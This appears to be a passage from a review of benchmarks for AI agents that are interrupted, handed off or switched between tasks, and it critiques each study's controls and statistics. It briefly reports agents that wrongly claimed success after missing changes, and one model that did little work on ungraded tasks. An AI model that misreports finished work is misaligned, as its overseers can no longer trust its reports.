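| Rewording | Five rewritten versions of each task | One alternative template per dataset |
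| Models | 15 proprietary | 9 open-weight |

An agent could therefore have a perfect robustness ratio in the Princeton study and still fail the stricter test, which requires identical answers. The reverse can also happen, because a model may be unaffected by a new template but misread a rewritten task.

In the Princeton figures, accuracy correlates only weakly with the rewording ratio, at 0.42 on GAIA and 0.12 when the scores for both benchmarks are combined. With 15 models, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderately strong relation. They also provide little evidence for or against Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' main claim, which is about how robustness changes as tasks get easier.

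All nine models had an accuracy between 95% and 97% on IMDB, but they changed their answer at least once on 6% to 19% of the reviews. A user could not tell from accuracy alone which models were steadier.

Rewording did less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA, and either study could explain why. The agents were more accurate on τ-bench, and the mastery argument predicts that rewording does less damage to tasks agents have mastered. But τ-bench also allows fewer actions, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Evaluators could separate these explanations by rewording open-ended tasks that agents almost always solve. If accuracy still fell sharply, mastery would not be enough to protect agents from rewording.

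## Interrupting a task and resuming it

An agent that is interrupted partway through a task has to deal with both the new event and the results of its own earlier actions. In one kind of interruption, the user changes the request while the same agent carries on with its context intact, which tests whether the agent can revise its plan. In the other, the work stops altogether, for instance because a session ends, and the same or another agent has to resume it later. This tests whether the agent can work out what the plan was and how far the work had got. Returning to a task after other work in the same session and following a specification that evolves over many rounds are separate problems.

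### When the user changes the request

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark called InterruptBench from 165 web tasks on a shopping site, a store's management system, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. A language model split each original request into an opening request and a later message. If the original request was "Find the cheapest blue kettle", the three kinds of split would look like this:

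- **Addition:** The user asks for the cheapest kettle, then says that it has to be blue.
- **Revision:** The user asks for the cheapest red kettle, then corrects the color to blue.
- **Retraction:** The user asks for the cheapest blue kettle with a thermometer, then drops the thermometer.

All three end at the same request, so the original answer key still applies. Zou and colleagues also required every update to be essential, meaning an agent that never received it should reach a different answer. They reviewed the messages by hand.

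Each test starts with a complete run on the opening request. If that run took 20 actions, the evaluator replays the first 12 (60%), inserts the user's message and lets the agent continue. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent needs after the message to complete task i. The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

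For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% by k = 10 and 55% by k = 30. By k = 30, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%, and three open-weight models reached 23% to 30%. Zou and colleagues take the small number of extra actions as a sign that successful agents reuse their earlier progress. But Opus averaged only 11 actions on these tasks without an update, so ten actions are nearly enough to complete a task from scratch.

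In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked to start from Randyland instead. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported the comparison for the wrong route.

### What the InterruptBench control measures

InterruptBench compares each interrupted run with a matched control, but the control never receives the update. It works on the opening request to the end, and the evaluator scores it against the final one. The published counts give these success rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

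| Type of update | Control, without the update | Interrupted, with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

The difference between the columns measures how well the agent uses new information. It is largest for revisions because an agent that keeps looking for a red kettle will almost never find the right blue one. It does not measure how much the interruption itself lowers the success rate, which would require a control where the agent has the full request from the start. If Opus solved 60% of the tasks in that control, interrupting it with an addition would lower its success rate by about 5 points, but if it solved 80%, the drop would be 25 points. Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is still a bottleneck for capable agents, but some of the failures they count may come from tasks that the agents cannot do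 even without an interruption.

The retraction figures also cast doubt on whether every update was essential, as the rule requires. If every update were essential, the control should nearly always fail, but it succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Either the extra condition often made no difference to the answer, or the agent ignored it.

There is some evidence that retractions hurt performance, because the models solved enough tasks in the control runs, which had no retraction, to make losses measurable. Mistral-Large-3 solved 21 tasks in the control runs and failed 10 of them when the retraction arrived. Opus solved 50 and failed 6 of them. Some of these losses are probably ordinary variation between runs, and repeating the control runs several times would show how many.

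Adding more interruptions raised the scores. Opus succeeded on 5% of tasks with no updates and on 21%, 36% and 42% with one, two and three. Each update supplied information the task required, so the increase reflects the added information, not an ability to tolerate interruptions. Zou and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.1 as an example of later updates interfering with earlier ones, but its success rate fell only from 21.2% to 20.6% between the second and third updates, a difference of one task.

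They also varied the timing of the interruption, and report that stronger models do better with late interruptions and weaker ones with early interruptions. Opus succeeded 47% of the time when the interruption came a fifth of the way through, and 55% to 57% of the time at the later points. The evidence on weaker models is unreliable because the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical to the last decimal at three of the four positions on all five websites, which is almost certainly a copying error.

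### Interrupting a voice agent

A spoken interruption adds the problem of knowing how much of a sentence the user heard. Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, tested this with 45 synthetic conversations in which an agent follows a fixed procedure, such as processing an insurance claim. The user cuts in at 428 points, in six ways:

- volunteering a relevant detail or asking a quick question;
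- asking the agent to hurry up;
- correcting something the user said earlier;
- switching to another topic;
- objecting to a request;
- making a sound such as "mm-hm" that asks for nothing.

The model being tested receives the conversation up to the interruption and produces the next reply. A language model then judges task fulfillment by comparing the reply with one from GPT-4o Audio and picking the one that better advances the procedure. It judges recovery quality by checking two to four conditions specific to the interruption, such as using the corrected email address and not repeating what the user already heard. The reply passes only if it meets all of these conditions.

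Different models lead on the two scores. Among 27 configurations, GPT Realtime 2 did best on task fulfillment, beating GPT-4o Audio 73% of the time, but passed only 62% of the recovery checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on had the highest pass rate, 70%, and won 59% of its comparisons.

The models differed most on the simplest interruption, an "mm-hm" from the user, after which the agent should continue its sentence from exactly where it stopped. OpenAI's models did so 7% to 31% of the time, the Gemini 2.5 models 62% to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 models only 13% to 32%. Strict grading may explain part of this, since a reply fails if it repeats a few words or acknowledges the sound, which many listeners would not mind. A deployed system's harness could also avoid the problem by not stopping the speech when the user only murmurs agreement.

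Salimi and colleagues compared 26 configurations with a baseline, GPT-4o Audio, and found that task fulfillment scores fell as conversations got longer for 24 of them. Scores fell about three times as fast for open-weight models as for closed ones. Because the scores are relative, a fall means that a model lost ground to the baseline, not necessarily that it got worse. When the team replaced the user's speech with a transcript, the Gemini models scored the same, while the open-weight models' win rate rose by about 8 points. Some of the open-weight models' failures therefore come from mishearing the user.

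The automatic judge is about as reliable as a human rater, which here means only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge agreed with human raters at 0.41 to 0.51, and the raters agreed with one another at 0.40 to 0.43. Human and automatic judging ranked the models in almost the same order.

IHBench scores only the wording of the next reply. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that silencing an agent does not necessarily stop an action already under way. An agent that stops talking when the user says "wait" may still let a payment go through, and a tester would discover this only by checking the account.

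### Stopping the work and resuming it

When work stops altogether, someone has to pass it on. A handoff is the passing of a partly finished task to another agent or a fresh session, with whatever record accompanies it. *ContinuityBench* turns existing agent benchmarks into tests of handoffs. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name, by Pandey (2026), tests switching between model providers when one fails.) It first runs each task without interruption. It then stops a run at a set point, leaves the environment exactly as the agent left it, and resumes the task with one of three records:

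- no information about the earlier work;
- a structured summary;
- the same kind of summary plus the full history of actions.

The source benchmark's scoring program then grades the result. Because the request never changes, the uninterrupted run serves as a control, which InterruptBench lacks. The difference between the two runs' scores measures how much stopping lowers performance.

The tasks came from τ-bench, from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and from TerminalBench, which sets command-line tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruption reduced average success by about a third, from 41.7% to 28.0%. If that average includes the runs resumed without a record, part of the fall is unavoidable. For example, an agent that takes over a customer's call with no notes cannot know what the customer has already said.

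These tests depend on restoring the environment correctly. If a file or database entry is missing after the restart, the agent may fail even if it made no mistake. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from errors, checks for this by comparing recorded tool outputs and database values with the restored ones before the model may act. Its simulated user also gives new replies in each continuation, because a recorded reply might answer a question that the new agent never asked.

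In *ContinuityBench*, the summary alone did better than the summary plus history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence that summaries are better, because if each comparison were a coin toss, the summary would still win at least 11 of 18 about a quarter of the time. The result does count against the assumption that a fuller record always helps. One failure pattern in the transcripts was "over-steering from richer context", which suggests that some agents gave the old history too much weight.

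A model's ordinary score may also be a poor predictor of how well it resumes a task. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed attempts. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on terminal tasks from a clean start but improved significantly when it had to recover from earlier mistakes.

### Four kinds of record for coding agents

The number of tasks solved is only one measure of a handoff, because a successor may finish the job but spend most of its effort finding out what its predecessor did. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured that effort in *Handoff Debt*, using 75 tasks chosen at random from the SWE-bench Verified tasks that developers estimated would take 15 minutes to four hours.

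They had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, start each task, and saved the state of the code at up to three points: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Some runs never failed a test, so this gave 181 handoff points. Three open-weight models then resumed from each point with four kinds of record:

- **Repository only:** the code as the first agent left it, with no history.
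- **Raw trace:** every command, output and edit up to that point.
- **Summary notes:** a free-form summary by the first model.
- **Structured notes:** a form with fixed fields, such as files changed, latest test result, remaining uncertainty and recommended next step.

Every successor also received the original task and a warning to check the record against the code before relying on it. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the median number of agent events in parentheses. An event is an action by the model or an observation from a tool.

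| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

In these medians, every record reduced effort by 20% to 59%. The smallest savings are less certain. When KC and Budathoki compared runs from the same handoff point, structured notes reduced Gemma's effort by 1% to 18%. The raw trace made the first prompt about 12 times as long as the repository-only prompt, but successors still read no more than half as much text in total because they explored less afterward.

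The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The raw trace gave all three successors a statistically significant gain, but the two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral.

These solved rates can overstate what the successor contributed, because the code at 61 of the 181 handoff points already passed the official tests. At those points, the successor needed to recognize that the work was done and leave it alone. A successor that submitted every repository unchanged would have scored 33.7%. Devstral without a record scored 34.3%, which is one more handoff point. Of the 84 handoff points that Qwen solved without a record, 54 were already solved when it took over.

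The 110 points where the code was unfinished, and where no earlier behavior had broken, are a better test of resuming work:

| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.6% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | 17.3% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Devstral | 13.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Most successors failed most of these regardless of what record they had, and Gemma did slightly worse with notes than with no record. Devstral had 27 more successes across all 181 points with the raw trace, but 11 of them came from no longer breaking code that already worked, which is useful but a different skill from finishing someone else's repair.

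Individual cases show why no format was always best. On one problem, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they named the bug and the relevant test and included doubts about the first agent's partial fix. On another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while successors given the raw trace or the free-form summary succeeded.

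### When a longer record helps

The raw trace usually did best in *Handoff Debt*, while in *ContinuityBench* the fuller record lost slightly more often than it won. But *Handoff Debt* gave successors either the history or notes, whereas *ContinuityBench* added the history to a summary. Their tasks also differed. A coding agent can rerun a test to check an old claim, but a customer service agent can't replay the conversation, and the customer may have moved on.

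The relative strength of the two models may matter as well. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a cheaper and a stronger model partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven switch points in the first half of a typical run. The second model always kept the edited files. What varied was whether it also received the full history, a summary by the first model, or no history. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved, counting only tasks that the first model had not finished before the switch:

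| Switch | Full history | Summary | No history | Cheaper model alone | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 79.2 |
| Luna to Sol | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 | 58.7 | 83.7 |
| Opus to Haiku | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| Sol to Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 | 63.6 | 85.8 |

Strong models taking over a task from a weaker model did best without its history, while weak models taking over from a stronger one did worst without its history. A plausible reason is that the history contains the first model's reasoning as well as the facts it found. That reasoning can lead a strong successor into mistakes it would not have made alone, but it can also give a weak successor ideas it would not have had. The pattern held for both pairs, although some differences were only a few points and each task ran once per condition.

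Some results in *Handoff Debt* fit this explanation. Qwen produced all the histories in the paper's main study. When the three successor models worked without a record, Qwen solved the most tasks and Devstral the fewest, and Devstral gained the most from Qwen's raw trace. But Qwen also did better with its own trace than without it, so relative strength can't explain all of the benefit. A direct test would vary the strength of both the original model and its successor on the customer-service and app tasks that *ContinuityBench* used.

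Ganz and colleagues also included a restart control, which most handoff tests leave out. In it, Opus, the stronger model, starts the task over, and the total cost includes Haiku's abandoned work. Restarting solved 79.2% of the tasks for $0.90 each, while continuing with the full history solved 69.2% for $1.61. When a stronger GPT model took over from a weaker one, continuing with the full history was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 against $0.51) but solved 16 percentage points fewer tasks. Without this control, a test can show that one record is better than another, but not whether either is better than starting over.

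### Finished actions, commitments and open work

Restarting is harmless when the unfinished work is a set of edits that an agent can throw away. It is harmful when the first agent has already changed something outside the session. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first agent picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. Then another agent takes over. It has to recover three things:

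| What carries over | In the example | Mistake if the successor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished actions | INV-42 has been paid | It pays the invoice again |
| Valid commitments | The user chose INV-42 | It switches to another invoice |
| Open work | The receipt still has to go out | It reports that the job is done |

The commitment exists before any money moves, so checking only the account would not reveal it. The unfinished work is also easy to miss, because a successor's own list of remaining steps doesn't show what the successor left out.

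Deng and colleagues therefore build the list before the successor proposes anything, using the request, the record so far and the tools' receipts. The successor must then submit a complete plan, and a program rejects the plan if it repeats a finished action or omits an open item. The job counts as complete only when new receipts confirm every item.

They tested the method by having GPT-5.4-mini start tasks and GPT-5.5 take over, and averaged success over five benchmarks. A plain takeover scored 58.9%. Giving the successor the list raised this to 62.1%, requiring a complete plan raised it to 65.4%, and adding the checks raised it to 70.8%, about the same as GPT-5.5 doing every task alone (69.6%). The list accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement, so telling a successor what remains is not enough to make it act on that information. About 40% of the tasks never reached GPT-5.5 under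 the full method, so the effect on those that did is probably larger than these averages suggest.

An audit found that the list contained only 62 of the 68 changes that the tasks required. The six missing changes were updates that the request implied without naming the item to be updated. Later checks blocked four of those jobs, and in the other two the agent wrongly reported success.

HSC-Bench tests the same distinction between having a record and acting on it. In Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, it comprises 300 tasks that ask a successor to find the relevant code in a repository and 739 synthetic tasks that ask it to continue a conversation, an order or a coding report. In one type of task, the user has settled on a plan and then changes the target region, and the successor should update the region but keep the plan. A task passes only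 if the successor meets all of its 8 to 17 criteria. GPT-5.4 passed these shares of the 739 tasks:

| Record | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript only | 44.7% |
| Structured list of facts, commitments, actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the evaluators | 85.3% |

The full history contains everything that happened, but the successor still has to work out which facts are current. When the evaluators supplied the correct state, they removed most of that work and the score rose by 27 points. A better record could add at most that much here, because the evaluators' version also told GPT-5.4 what the scoring program expected.

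Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were best at finding code, but GPT-5.4 was best at continuing the work. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the continuation tasks, and its trial answers determined which ones stayed in the benchmark, so the remaining tasks may suit it. The structured list raised the pass rates of all six models by 7 to 12 points over the recent transcript. But when Li, Maeda and colleagues changed the scoring to also require a correct report of the order status, every model except GPT-5.4 did worse with the list than with the transcript, though most of those losses were within the margin of error.

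Successors rarely repeated an action when the record clearly showed it was finished. In 19 tasks, the structured list included the first agent's completed update to a delivery address. Across the six models, the successor updated the address again in 2 of 114 runs. Repeating an address update does no harm, but repeating payments at the same rate would be serious.

Records can also be missing or wrong, so the successor has to inspect the environment itself. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 362 generated command-line tasks in which the existing to-do items, calendar entries and messages are partial, outdated or conflicting. A program scores the final state, so an agent can take any route to it. On tasks where an agent must resume an interrupted workflow, success ranged from 17% to 90% across seven models. Claude models did far better than GPT models, and Lai and colleagues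 attribute most of the gap to whether an agent looked at the existing state before acting. Scenarios average only about 20 tasks each, so small differences mean little, but luck cannot explain a gap that wide.

The same models almost never created duplicates, scoring 95% to 100% on the tasks that tested for this. They did worst when the inherited work was wrong. No model solved more than 17.4% of these tasks, and some solved none. In one, an earlier agent had left an outdated follow-up for a software release in Seattle, and the successor had to remove it, create the correct one and add a matching calendar event. In tasks like this, many models found the outdated item and began to replace it, but stopped before they had removed the old version and finished the new one.

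## Switching between unfinished tasks

During a long session, a user might ask an agent for a new feature, report a bug in another part of the program, and return to the feature an hour later with both jobs unfinished. The agent then has to keep the jobs separate and resume each one where it stopped. Unlike in a handoff, the agent can draw on its own history, but that history also includes its work on the other job.

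### What switching costs people

The idea of testing task switching comes from psychology experiments in which volunteers alternate between simple tasks, such as naming an object's color and then its shape. *Task switching* (2003), a review of such experiments, reports that people respond substantially more slowly just after a switch and usually make more errors. A chance to prepare reduces this "switch cost" but does not remove it. The review attributes the cost partly to the time people need to get ready for the new task and partly to carry-over from the old one.

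In longer tasks, people also have to remember what they were doing. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer or more demanding interruptions. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, studied 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveyed another 414. In the recorded sessions, they resumed programming within a minute only 10% of the time, and started editing without first looking at other parts of the code only 7% of the time.

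Interruption does not account for all of that delay. In the conference version of the study, Parnin and Rugaber counted any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break, without knowing its cause. They suggest that programmers may have been debugging in the sessions with no edit in the first half hour, which made up about 30% of the total.

### What differs in a model

A person's memory of a task fades during an interruption, but a language model's context keeps the earlier text word for word. All of that text, including text about other tasks, can influence the next output. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues with Vicuna-13B, an older open model. The model answered every question about a set of short stories correctly when it read each story separately. With eight stories in one context, its accuracy fell to about 75%, although its weights (the numbers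 it learned in training) had not changed.

The context also has a maximum length. When a session approaches it, many harnesses summarize the older parts, and the agent loses whatever the summary omits. An agent that returns to a task can therefore fail because the summary left out details it needs, or because the context still contains too much text about other tasks.

### Choosing the control

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) was the first formal study of task switches within a conversation. The researchers gave a model several exchanges from one task, such as summarizing news, followed by a single question from another, such as algebra. They filled the earlier exchanges with correct answers so that earlier mistakes by the model could not affect the result. As a control, they asked the same final question with no history.

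They also proposed a measure of sensitivity that needs no answer key:

τ = average of log [P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h)]

Here u is the final question, h is the history, and r* is the answer the model gives without the history. If τ is positive, the history makes that answer less likely, but the model's accuracy can still improve. When Llama 2 7B classified film reviews after answering questions about tweets, τ was 2.77, so its original answers typically became about 16 times less likely, but its accuracy rose by 2.7%.

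Switching tasks had mixed effects on accuracy. After six exchanges on another task, GPT-4's accuracy on algebra fell by 8% to 9%, but its accuracy on film reviews changed by no more than 1%. Mistral-7B did 23% worse at algebra after summarizing news and 12% better after classifying film reviews. These models are several generations old, so the method matters more than the figures.

A control with no history differs from the test in more than the switch. The prompt is shorter, and it contains no earlier exchanges whose style the model might copy. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, therefore gave the control the same number of exchanges, but from the same task as the final question:

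switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

Both conversations now have a history, so having one cannot explain the difference between them. But exchanges from the same task also serve as worked examples. Suppose a model scores 70 with no history, 80 after the same task and 70 after another task. The formula gives a loss of 12.5%, even though the model did no worse after the other task than with no history. Running all three conditions would separate interference from the loss of useful examples. Studies of people use more than one baseline for a similar reason. *Multitasking*, an editorial on that research, distinguishes blocks of trials with a single task from mixed blocks, where the task sometimes repeats and sometimes changes.

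Kawarada and colleagues tested four models on six tasks, three of which included images. After five text-only exchanges, scores on the image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after exchanges from the same task. When the models switched from images to text, the loss was only 1% to 8%. The researchers suggest that a long text history overwhelms the models' processing of images.

The paper's examples suggest a simpler cause for part of the loss. The scoring penalized longer answers even when they were right, and the control had just shown the model several short answers. After a text history, a model answered one question with "Yes, the leaves are large" where the key had "yes". GPT-4.1-mini's average answer on one set of image questions grew from 1.7 words to 3.7 when the history came from an academic test. Grading the answers by meaning would show how much of the loss remained.

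### Two hundred interrupted coding tasks

*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma et al., 2026) tests whether coding agents can return to unfinished work. The benchmark has 200 "focus" tasks from 19 Python projects. Each task arrives as a series of requests, which the team reconstructed from the project's bug reports, proposed changes and reviewers' comments. In one task, the agent must first let a program start a second program in a new session, and then let it pass open files to that second program. The last request is to make the two features work together, which the agent will probably fail to do if it has lost track of the first request.

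Every focus task runs in two separate sessions. If A is the focus task and B, C, D and E are four other unfinished tasks from the same project, the schedules might look like this:

| Session | Order of requests |
|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | A1, A2, A3, submit A |
| Switched | A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2, B2, C2, D2, E2, A3, submit A |

The actual schedules vary. The median switched session has 22 requests, 15 moves between tasks and three returns to the focus task.

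Each task has its own copy of the project's files that persists throughout the session, so work on B cannot overwrite work on A. The conversation is the main thing the tasks share. Each message gives the folder to use and the current request, but no reminder of earlier work. At the end, the same hidden tests grade the focus task in both sessions, and the other four tasks do not count. Unlike the control in InterruptBench, the uninterrupted session includes every request for the graded task, so the gap between the two sessions is a real loss in performance.

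Chang and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of focus tasks solved, and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Model (harness) | Uninterrupted | Switched | Gap | Gap, nearby code | Gap, distant code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
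| GLM-5.3 (OpenCode) | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K3 (KimiCode) | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (OpenCode) | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex) | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Gemini CLI) | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

All seven models did worse in the switched sessions, by 11.5 points on average. A model that loses fewer points is not always steadier. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6.5 points, but that was 22% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, the same proportion as for Claude Opus 5.

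GLM-5.3 moved from third place to first in the ranking, and the other six configurations stayed in the same order. It finished 1.5 points, or three tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5, and each configuration ran each session only once. GLM-5.3 also seems to have done much less work on the interrupting tasks. Resumed work on the focus task made up 84% of the tokens in its switched sessions, compared with 24% to 34% for the other six. Because the interrupting tasks do not count toward the score, an agent that puts little effort into them has less to keep separate and loses no points. Scoring all five tasks would remove this advantage.

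Switching also increased token use. The resumed stages of the focus task used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as an entire uninterrupted session. The agents made about the same number of model calls in those stages, or fewer, so the increase probably came from each call processing a longer history.

### Two failures up close

Chang and colleagues read some of the transcripts and describe two recurring problems. One is confusion between tasks. In a task from the Moto project, GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right folder and made the intended repair, but when submitting, it inspected the changes in all five folders and did not produce a usable patch. It had passed every test in the uninterrupted session.

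The other problem is losing track of earlier requirements. A task from Click, a library for building command-line programs, involved options that are switched on by default. The first request concerned defaults written into the code, and a later one extended the rule to defaults that a function calculates. In the uninterrupted session, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applied the same rule to both. After the interruptions, it handled calculated defaults correctly but left an error in how it handled defaults written into the code. It passed only three of the seven tests for new behavior.

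The Click example is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears. According to the transcript, the agent decided that the first request needed no further work and then left the task. The mistake may therefore have begun before any interruption, and it might also have occurred in another uninterrupted run.

### Switching or a longer session?

A switched session is also much longer than its control, so the gap reflects the effects of both switching and length. Agents could get at most three extensions of the 15-minute time limit per session, and a session with more requests is more likely to use them up.

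Adding neutral text to the control is one way to separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. Adapala (2025) did this in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, using questions that require several facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% correctly with only the relevant text, 82% with neutral filler added, and 72% when passages from unrelated documents made up 80% of the prompt. This suggests that content matters as well as length, but only this model gave clear results. Of the other four, three scored zero even without distractions, and GPT-4o often left out its final answer.

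For Switch-SWE, a better control would have the agent do all its work on B, C, D and E before starting A, the focus task. The session would contain the same requests as the switched one, but the agent would never have to leave A and return to it. The 11.5-point gap would disappear if switching caused it, and remain if the cause was the amount of other work in the conversation.

### Interruptions in distant parts of the code

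In half of the switched sessions, the interrupting tasks were "near", meaning their official fixes changed different files from the focus task's fix but shared at least one folder with it. In the other half, they were "far", with no folder in common. The average loss was 8.1 points after near interruptions and 14.9 points after far ones, and all seven configurations lost more after far interruptions.

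This is surprising if the main problem is confusion, because tasks in the same folder should be easier to mix up. Adapala found that distracting text did more harm the more it resembled the real task. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may instead help by giving the agent information about the code it can reuse when it returns.

The design can show only an association between distance and the larger loss, because the near and far groups contain different focus tasks, 100 in each, which may differ in other ways that affect how hard they are to resume. Five of the seven configurations did better on the far tasks without interruptions, so the far tasks were not simply harder. But the team chose the focus tasks partly by how agents had performed on them in earlier runs, which could have affected the two groups differently. To test whether distance causes the larger loss, evaluators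 could run the same focus task twice, once with near interruptions and once with far ones.

### Adding a context manager

Chang and colleagues then built a plug-in for OpenCode, an open-source harness, that changes which parts of the conversation the model receives. It leaves the model, the files and the stored conversation as they are. When a new request arrives, the plug-in works as follows:

1. A separate model call decides which task the request belongs to, using its goal and any folders or code it mentions.
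2. The plug-in selects the earlier exchanges about that task and closely related ones, keeping each request together with the actions and tool results that followed it. Shared instructions stay in. If the model's confidence in its decision is below 0.8, the plug-in keeps the full history.
3. It adds a short record of the task's goal, requirements, progress, remaining work and open questions. The record distinguishes what the user asked for and what the tools showed from what the agent merely claimed.
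4. The coding model receives the new request with the selected history and the record. The user's original requests remain word for word, and the record replaces older exchanges only if it covers them.
5. After the work, another model call updates the record.

When OpenCode compresses a long conversation, the plug-in also tells it to preserve the requirements and progress of every task, including suspended ones. The extra model calls count toward the agent's time limit.

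The team tested the selection of history alone (steps 1 and 2) and then the full plug-in with two models:

| Model | Version | Uninterrupted | Switched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Standard OpenCode | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| | History selection | 45.5 | 42.5 | 3.0 |
| | Full plug-in | 46.0 | 47.0 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Standard OpenCode | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| | History selection | 49.5 | 46.5 | 3.0 |
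| | Full plug-in | 49.5 | 48.5 | 1.0 |

Selecting the relevant history produced most of the improvement, 11 of the 15.5 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Uninterrupted scores hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from better coding in general. The gap of −1.0 is a difference of only two tasks, so it does not show that interruptions help.

### Is context switching a model ability?

With the same weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 15 points from switching between tasks in one version of the harness and none in another. The original results therefore don't show that the model itself is bad at switching. The loss depends on both the model and the harness, which supports Truong and Koyejo's view that evaluators should treat the two as one test subject.

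The model still matters, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 had very different gaps in the standard version of OpenCode, although GLM-5.3's lighter work on the other tasks may explain part of the difference. Chang and colleagues did not run any model in two different harnesses, so for the other five configurations their results cannot separate the effects of the model and the harness. Running every model in every harness would separate them. If a model kept a small gap in every harness, it would be reasonable to credit the model.

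By default, the plug-in has the coding model itself sort the requests and write the task records. The model can evidently match requests to tasks when that is all it has to do, but it does not do so reliably while also writing code. DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that they too depend heavily on notes when they resume interrupted work.

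Every request in Switch-SWE names the folder for its task, which makes it easier to match requests to tasks than it would be in practice. A real user might write "now fix the other thing", and if the system guessed the wrong task, the agent would not see the history it needs. Repeating the test without folder names would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Many office tasks in one session

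An office worker may have dozens of jobs open at once, far more than the five in Switch-SWE. Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, a study from Microsoft, gave agents between 12 and 46 tasks in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other programs in a single session of up to six hours. They also built a framework, CORPGEN, to help agents cope. It plans the work at several levels, gives complex operations to sub-agents with their own separate contexts, stores information outside the context, and summarizes long histories. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

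| Agent | About 12 tasks | 46 tasks | 46 tasks with CORPGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 16.7 | 8.7 | 16.3 |
| The OpenAI agent with hierarchical planning | 25.0 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Jaye and colleagues conclude that agents built for single tasks degrade badly when they have many, and they blame crowded contexts, confusion between tasks, dependencies, and the effort of deciding what to do next. A decline is plausible, but the numbers of completed tasks are very small. The three agents completed one, two and three of 12 tasks, so a single extra success would have raised a score by about 8 percentage points. Two of the agents are also versions of the same system, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

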